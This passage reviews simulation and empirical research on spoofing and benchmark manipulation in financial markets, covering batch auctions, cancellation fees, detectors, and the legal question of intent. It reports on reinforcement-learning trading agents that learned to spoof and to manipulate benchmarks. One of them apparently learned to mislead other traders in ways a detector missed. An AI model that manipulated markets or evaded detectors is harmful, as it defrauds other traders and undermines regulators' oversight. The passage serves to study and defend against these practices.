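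This adjustment raised profits with or without a spoofer. In the low-shock market, surplus without spoofing reached about 42,600, compared with 42,100 in the better of the two standard HBL equilibria. In the high-shock market, surplus was about 42,200 without a spoofer and between 41,500 and 41,800 with one. Spoof orders still misled traders, and prices still jumped when spoofing began, but they recovered sooner, perhaps because the extra trades gave HBL traders better information.

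Traders who combined the two changes got both benefits. Surplus was generally higher than with standard HBL, and it stayed in roughly the same range whether or not a spoofer was present. The high-shock market was again the least favourable. Without spoofing, its equilibria with the combined strategies yielded a surplus of between 41,800 and 42,000, less than with the price adjustment alone.

### Matching orders in batches

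A frequent call market collects orders for a short interval and matches them together at the end, instead of matching each order on arrival. Supporters mainly want to end the race for speed, since being slightly faster than a rival gives a trader little advantage when both must wait for the same auction. In the 2023 talk, Wang listed frequent call markets alongside cloaking as ways to weaken spoofing.

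In *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets*, Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2022) tested how well frequent call markets resist spoofing, using a model much like Wang's. They simulated 100 or 200 traders for 2,000 steps, with either continuous matching or an auction every 10 steps. In both kinds of market, the spoofer tried to keep a buy order for 200 units one tick below the best bid. The researchers also varied how strongly the fundamental value returned to its mean.

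| Traders | Pull towards the mean | Spoofer's surplus, continuous | Spoofer's surplus, batches | Spoof units filled, continuous | Spoof units filled, batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 6,664 | −20,796 | 3.2 | 1,457.3 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 4,749 | −23,405 | 3.0 | 1,605.4 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 3,391 | −5,135 | 1.5 | 485.0 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2,357 | −3,518 | 1.8 | 570.7 |

The spoofer loses heavily in the batch markets because it gets no new information between auctions. Its order goes stale, other traders sell to it, and it ends up with hundreds of units it did not intend to buy. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by slowing down the spoofer in a continuous market, and it began to lose money there too.

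Spoofing reduced the other traders' average surplus by 5% to 9% in the continuous markets but raised it by 3% to 6% in the batch markets, where they profited from the spoofer's mistakes. When traders could choose to spoof, they did so with probability 18% or 29% in the continuous markets of 200 traders and never in the batch markets.

Batch auctions stop spoofing from being worthwhile, but they don't protect the market's efficiency if somebody spoofs anyway. In the batch markets, spoofing cut the share of possible gains that traders achieved from 75–80% to 60–63%. In the continuous markets, the share fell from 62–68% to 50–55%, a drop of about the same size.

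Liu and colleagues also tried ending each auction at a random time, 0 to 20 steps after the previous one. This increased the spoofer's losses by 5% to 7% without reducing efficiency, but the spoofer was already losing more than 20,000, so further deterrence was hardly necessary.

These results are weaker evidence than the size of the losses suggests. Liu and colleagues ran each game only 100 times, compared with thousands of runs in Wang's experiments. Their spoofer uses a routine designed for continuous markets, and they did not test one designed for auctions. They also describe the HBL traders as seeing only the best prices and past trades, so it is unclear how an order behind the best bid misleads them. These details don't affect the basic argument that spoofing is safe only for someone who can cancel in time, and that batch auctions make this harder.

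### Charging for cancellations

Spoofers cancel nearly all the orders they place, so one remedy is to charge a fee for cancelling. Wang and colleagues cite Prewit, and Biais and Woolley, as advocates of such a fee. But market makers also cancel constantly, because they have to update their offers whenever the price moves. A fee might lead them to offer less or to widen the gap between their buying and selling prices.

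If the simulated spoofer replaced its order only 100 times in a run, it would cancel 20,000 units. By a rough calculation, a fee of 0.003 ticks per cancelled unit would then wipe out the 42 to 61 that spoofing adds to its profit. A real spoofer who traded in larger quantities could afford a higher fee. Wang and colleagues did not simulate a fee, so its effect on the rest of their market is unknown.

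Jacob Leal and Napoletano (2016), in *Market Stability vs. Market Resilience*, simulated cancellation fees in a market with fast and slow traders but no spoofer, so their results show the side effects of a fee but not how well it deters manipulation. Fees made prices less volatile and sudden crashes less frequent, but the remaining crashes lasted longer. Fast traders in the model sometimes cause a crash by crowding onto the selling side, but they also help end it by quickly supplying new orders. A rule requiring orders to stay in the book for a minimum time had the same mixed effect.

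### Detecting spoofers

If regulators could reliably identify spoofers, exchanges would have less need to change the rules for everyone. But spoofers are hard to catch because honest traders also cancel orders frequently and exchange records do not show intent. Wang argued in 2019 that a detector should analyse everything a trader does over a period, including how the trader responds to changes in the market. Such detectors are usually trained on many examples labelled as honest or manipulative, which real markets do not provide.

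The spoofer's identity is known in a simulation, so a simulator can produce any number of correctly labelled order records. But a detector trained on these records may learn quirks of the simulator and then fail on a real exchange. Wang proposed using a neural network to make the simulated records look like real ones while preserving the behaviour each label describes. In preliminary work, Wang, Wellman and others had used a similar method to generate realistic orders for a whole market, which is easier than imitating individual traders.

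Real spoofers may also behave differently from the programmed one, especially if they know a detector is in use. Wang and Wellman found in *Market Manipulation* (2020) that spoofing adapted to escape detectors lost part of its effect, so a detector may reduce the harm even from spoofers it fails to catch.

Known cases of manipulation are scarce, even for recent work that starts from real order books. Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, used one day of NASDAQ records for Cisco, Tesla and Intel. The data contained no reported manipulation, so they inserted artificial spoofing spread over several price levels. Many earlier detectors used only the best prices, where spoofers seldom place their orders. Lin and Yang trained neural networks to summarise five levels of the book, using a small number of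 labelled cases to separate normal activity from manipulation.

Their best detector caught 95% of the inserted cases, but only 40% of its alarms were correct. For most of the other networks they tried, at most about a fifth of the alarms were correct. They deliberately favoured catching more cases over avoiding false alarms, which makes sense if a person reviews each alarm. On a real exchange, the proportion of false alarms would be higher if spoofing is rarer than in their test data. Since they wrote the spoofing themselves, the detector may also do worse on kinds of manipulation they didn't think to insert, a weakness the test shares with simulators.

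Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, avoided the need for labels by calculating whether a spoofer could have expected to profit from placing each order. They used Bitcoin and Ether orders from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (the paper dates them to both 2022 and 2024). They trained a small neural network to predict how the price would move in the second after each new order, then used its predictions to calculate the expected profit, allowing for the chance that somebody would fill the order. Larger orders and orders closer to the best price generally had more effect on the predicted price, which agrees with Wang's finding that spoofing works best just behind the best bid.

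Fabre and Challet concluded that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market, though many of those orders may have come from people who simply wanted to trade. The researchers could not see which orders on the other side of the book belonged to the same trader, so they could not check whether anyone had profited from the price change. An exchange that holds the account records could make that check, and a calculation fast enough to run as orders arrive would help it decide which accounts to examine first.

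## Algorithms that learn to manipulate without being told to

The spoofers in most of these experiments were programmed to spoof, but in 2016 Wellman worried that trading algorithms would learn to manipulate markets by themselves. He studied this possibility with Megan Shearer, a computer scientist at Michigan, and Gabriel Rauterberg, a law professor there, using a kind of manipulation that needs no false orders.

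### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

A price benchmark summarises prices in one market, and contracts elsewhere use it to settle what one party owes another. The S&P 500 is one, and so was LIBOR, a London interest rate that supported more than $300 trillion of loans. Banks supplied the figures for LIBOR, and after a scandal over false reports, regulators pushed for benchmarks calculated from actual trades. These are harder to manipulate, but a trader can still move them by trading.

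Manipulating a benchmark usually means paying too much or selling too cheaply, which only makes sense for someone with a larger stake elsewhere. Such stakes are common. The economist Zhang (2019) notes that the contracts settled on a benchmark often far exceed the trades that determine it.

Suppose a benchmark is the average price of all units traded in a day, and 90 units have traded at $100 each. A manipulator holds contracts on 400 units, which pay it $400 for every dollar the benchmark rises. It buys 10 more units at $110 each, although they are worth only $100 each to it. The sellers value them at $103 each and would not have sold at $100. The benchmark rises to $101.

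| | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Manipulator, on the 10 units | −$100 |
| Manipulator, on its contracts | +$400 |
| Sellers of the 10 units | +$70 |
| Other side of the contracts | −$400 |
| Everyone together | −$30 |

The manipulator makes $300. The sellers also gain, and the people on the other side of the contracts pay for both gains. The missing $30 is wasted because ten units went from people who valued them at $103 to someone who values them at $100.

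The manipulator would have broken even with only 100 contracts. Zhang's observation matters because, in this simple case, manipulation is profitable when the manipulator's contracts cover more units than the whole day's trading, however large the overpayment.

### The hand-built manipulator

Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, put one such trader, the manipulator, into a small version of the market from the spoofing studies, alongside ten background traders. The benchmark is the average price of all trades in the run. The manipulator's outside contracts cover 40 units, four times the most it may hold in the market. In some runs the contracts pay off when the benchmark rises, and in others when it falls.

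All the traders use zero intelligence (ZI) strategies, but the manipulator adds a fixed amount to each of its prices to raise the benchmark, or subtracts it to lower the benchmark. The amount could be 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. Shearer and colleagues ran at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies they examined and looked for equilibria, as in the spoofing studies. In every setting they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose 2,500. The manipulator requests a profit of at most 1,000, so when it uses this amount to raise the benchmark, it bids 1,500 to 2,500 more than its estimate of a unit's value.

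The gains and losses had the same signs as in the example:

- The manipulator lost money in the market but made more than that on its contracts.
- The background traders gained, because somebody was offering them unusually good prices.
- The surplus from trading alone fell, because the bad prices sent units to the wrong owners.
- The traders' total surplus, including the manipulator's contracts, rose.

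The total in the last result includes the manipulator's winnings on its contracts but omits the losses of the people on the other side, who are not in the model. If the contracts only move money between the two sides, counting those losses turns the increase into a net loss. The result also means that the background traders have no reason to avoid or report the manipulator, whereas in the spoofing experiments the traders who learned from the order book were the victims.

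Two features of the model limit its use for estimating the size of manipulation's effects. ZI traders don't learn from past prices, so the manipulator has to pay for all of the movement in the benchmark. Traders using heuristic belief learning (HBL) might treat its high bids as new information and move the price further at no extra cost to the manipulator. The model also takes the contracts as given. In practice, people who expected manipulation would ask for better terms or stop using the benchmark, which is a different kind of harm.

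### The agent trained on profit

A hand-built manipulator shows that manipulation is profitable, but a person had to design its strategy. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) added strategies produced by deep reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a neural network. A version co-authored by Wellman followed at a conference in 2023. The background traders still used ZI strategies. The learning agent's reward was its profit, including profit from the benchmark contracts, and it learned to manipulate.

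The payoffs followed the same pattern as before. Manipulation lost the agent money in the market but earned it significantly more on the benchmark. The traders' total surplus rose, although the surplus from trading fell.

The agent's designers did not tell it to move the benchmark, but they gave it an incentive to do so. An agent rewarded only for its market profit would have had no incentive to make trades that lose money. A bank could create the same incentive to move the benchmark by accident if it trained an algorithm on the profit of a whole trading desk that holds benchmark contracts.

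### How readily algorithms learn this

Spoofing looks harder to learn because it takes a sequence of actions, of which only the last earns anything. The RL spoofer in the 2024 liquidity study doesn't provide evidence either way, because it was given the spoof order and learned only what price to sell at.

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, left more for the agent to decide. His simulated stock market had 1,000 traders who traded on their own valuations and ten fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. The learning agent could buy immediately, place a large buy order a little below the market, cancel or refresh that order, sell everything, or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small cost for each message to the exchange.

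An agent that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing earned about $400 a day. With the full set of actions, the agent learned to buy stock, place large buy orders it didn't need, and sell after the price rose. It earned between $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of the large orders. A neural network that Byrd had trained to recognise spoofing gave the agent's behaviour an average score of 0.755 out of 1, compared with 0.842 for a spoofer he had programmed.

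Multiplying Byrd's per-trader averages by the number of traders shows that, with the largest orders, the ten fast traders together lost about $7 million a day. The spoofer collected less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the other 1,000 traders.

Byrd then trained the agent to avoid spoofing, either by cutting its reward when the detector responded or by making suspicious actions less likely. Its detector score fell below 0.1 and it still earned about $20,000 a day, so he concludes that it remained profitable without spoofing. But nine of the ten fast traders lost about $85,000 each per day on average, compared with less than $2,000 when the tenth was honest. The agent may have learned to mislead them in ways the detector doesn't recognise.

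Byrd's agent also had less to discover than one that invents spoofing from nothing, because Byrd had chosen the size of the large order and how far below the market it sat. The agent only had to discover when to use it.

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, asked when manipulation is the best strategy available, because any algorithm that learns well enough will then end up there. Their trader is a market maker that wants to keep its inventory near zero. If it holds q units and offers one for sale at the best ask, its expected payoff for that step is

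p × (s/2 + α(2q − 1)) − αq²

where p is the chance that the order fills, s is the gap between the best bid and ask, and α measures how much the market maker dislikes holding inventory. Anything that raises p is worth having, and the state of the order book affects p a good deal. In Apple's shares in April 2023, an order to sell at the best ask had a 10.5% chance of filling within a second when sell orders dominated the best prices, and 19.1% when buy orders did.

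A market maker with units to sell can therefore post a large buy order, wait for the book to tilt, and then offer its units. The main risk is that the large order fills and leaves it with more to sell. Cartea and colleagues proved that an algorithm will learn this tactic for some values of α if sell orders fill more readily than buy orders when the book is heavy with buyers, and buy orders fill more readily than sell orders when it is heavy with sellers. They found that Apple, Amazon and Intel shares on Nasdaq met both conditions at all three time intervals they checked.

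An algorithm can learn to manipulate a market even if its designer gives it no "manipulate" action. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, stresses that each action is harmless on its own and only the sequence is manipulative. García Arenas also finds that algorithms more tolerant of holding inventory manipulate more often, and that two market makers' algorithms can learn to coordinate their manipulation.

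The conditions are easy to meet, perhaps too easy. The fill rates come from moments when the book was mostly tilted by people who really wanted to trade. The basic model assumes that one large order always tilts the book and has the same effect, though an extension lets the order fail some of the time. The theorem describes where learning ends but not how long it takes. Consistent with the liquidity experiments, the algorithm stops manipulating as the gap between bid and ask shrinks to zero, because waiting for a better price no longer gains it anything.

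*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) examines how much experience an algorithm needs to learn price manipulation. Its market has no order book, only a rule for how trades move the price. Under this rule, a trade ten times larger moves the price only about 26% more. A trader can exploit this by buying in many small pieces, each of which pushes the price up, and then selling everything at once.

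After 500 practice runs, Tsaknaki and colleagues' RL agent made a small but statistically significant profit when price volatility was low or moderate. At moderate volatility, it beat a rival method that knew the correct form of the rule but had to estimate its parameters from data, even when the rival had ten times as much data. At low volatility, the rival won if it had the larger sample. At the highest volatility, which the researchers took from Microsoft's share price, no method made a significant profit, not even strategies calculated with full knowledge of the market. The gains there were too small to stand out from the noise, so the agent's failure isn't evidence that RL is bad at finding manipulation.

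The successes are less impressive than they look, though, because the reward and the rules together favour buying and then selling, the manipulation the agent was supposed to discover. The reward defined in the paper counts the price of each purchase as income, so it favours buying and does not measure the agent's profit. The rules then force the agent to sell whatever it holds at the last step. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent sold first instead.

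Byrd's experiment is the best of these demonstrations that an agent can learn to spoof by seeking only profit, but it depended on a convenient set of actions and a large reward. Real trading firms are likely to give their algorithms those actions, since nearly every trading algorithm needs to place and cancel orders. It is much less clear whether real markets offer such a large reward.

### Intent and the law

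The US ban on spoofing covers only orders that a trader intends, when placing them, to cancel before they fill. Byrd points out that the US futures regulator's guidance excludes merely reckless trading, so a firm whose algorithm learned to spoof by accident might not be breaking the rule. In a 2021 draft, Michael Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman argued more broadly that manipulation law generally requires both intent and a manipulative act, and that a learned strategy may not clearly show either. The benchmark manipulator is the harder case because it places no false orders and all its trades are real purchases or sales.

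Intent can be much easier to establish when the manipulator is human. In June 2026 the fund manager Mingran Wang (a different person from the researcher Xintong Wang) pleaded guilty to securities fraud over more than 3,000 instances of spoofing between 2021 and 2024. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), he made about $1.3 million, or roughly $430 per instance. The authorities alleged that he chose thinly traded US certificates for foreign shares, where a few orders could move the price, and that he placed his spoof orders through one broker and his real ones through another, often in his wife's account.

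Investigators said they found notes on his computer stating that the "most important thing is to hide" and that he should randomise his pattern. Other notes outlined a cover story and the option of claiming that he had never heard of spoofing. A search of his home turned up a book called *How Stocks Are Manipulated*.

An RL agent leaves no such notes, but its reward function, training records and test results could show what its owners knew. A firm that saw its algorithm spoofing in tests and used it anyway would have trouble calling the result an accident. Because a firm that never checked would be in a better position, the law would have the awkward effect of discouraging firms from checking.

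One remedy is to require firms to check their algorithms for manipulation. EU rules already require them to test that their algorithms do not behave in unintended ways. Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require the use of detectors like his during training. He concedes that a detector discourages only the manipulation it recognises, and his results suggest that an agent may learn which manipulation it misses.

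Another option is to define manipulation by conduct instead of intent. Cartea and colleagues' definition would do this. It covers placing a large order on one side of the book and then an order on the side where the trader wants to trade. It includes large orders that expire or get filled, which the US definition can miss.

The strongest objection is that honest traders do the same things. *A Contextual Approach to Benchmark Manipulation Claims*, by Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that works on such disputes, notes that hedging and index rebalancing often produce the same patterns around a benchmark as manipulation does. A fund that must match an index has to trade when the index is set, and it may well move the price. A rule that ignored the fund's reasons for trading could punish it for doing its job, but considering those reasons would bring intent back in. For benchmarks, a regulator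 could at least ask whether the trader held contracts that gained from the price movement, but hedgers often hold those too.

Wellman has long thought the existing rules inadequate for such agents. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite his 2017 paper with Uday Rajan on the ethics of trading agents as arguing that autonomous traders may create new forms of market abuse and strain rules written around human intent. In September 2023 he testified on AI in finance before the US Senate Banking Committee. The Well News' *Financial Experts Advise Lawmakers on Future for AI* reported that he saw both promises and perils that nobody had foreseen.

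Wellman, Shearer and Rauterberg are working toward benchmarks that are hard to manipulate in the first place, which would avoid the question of intent. They observe that regulators have asked for robust methods without specifying how a benchmark should use trades, and that the firms that run benchmarks bear little of the cost when one is bad. The example with the ten overpriced units suggests that regulators could specify how many trades a benchmark should average. If the benchmark had averaged 1,000 trades instead of 100, the manipulator would have needed contracts on more than 1,000 units to make a profit, and would have lost money with its 400.
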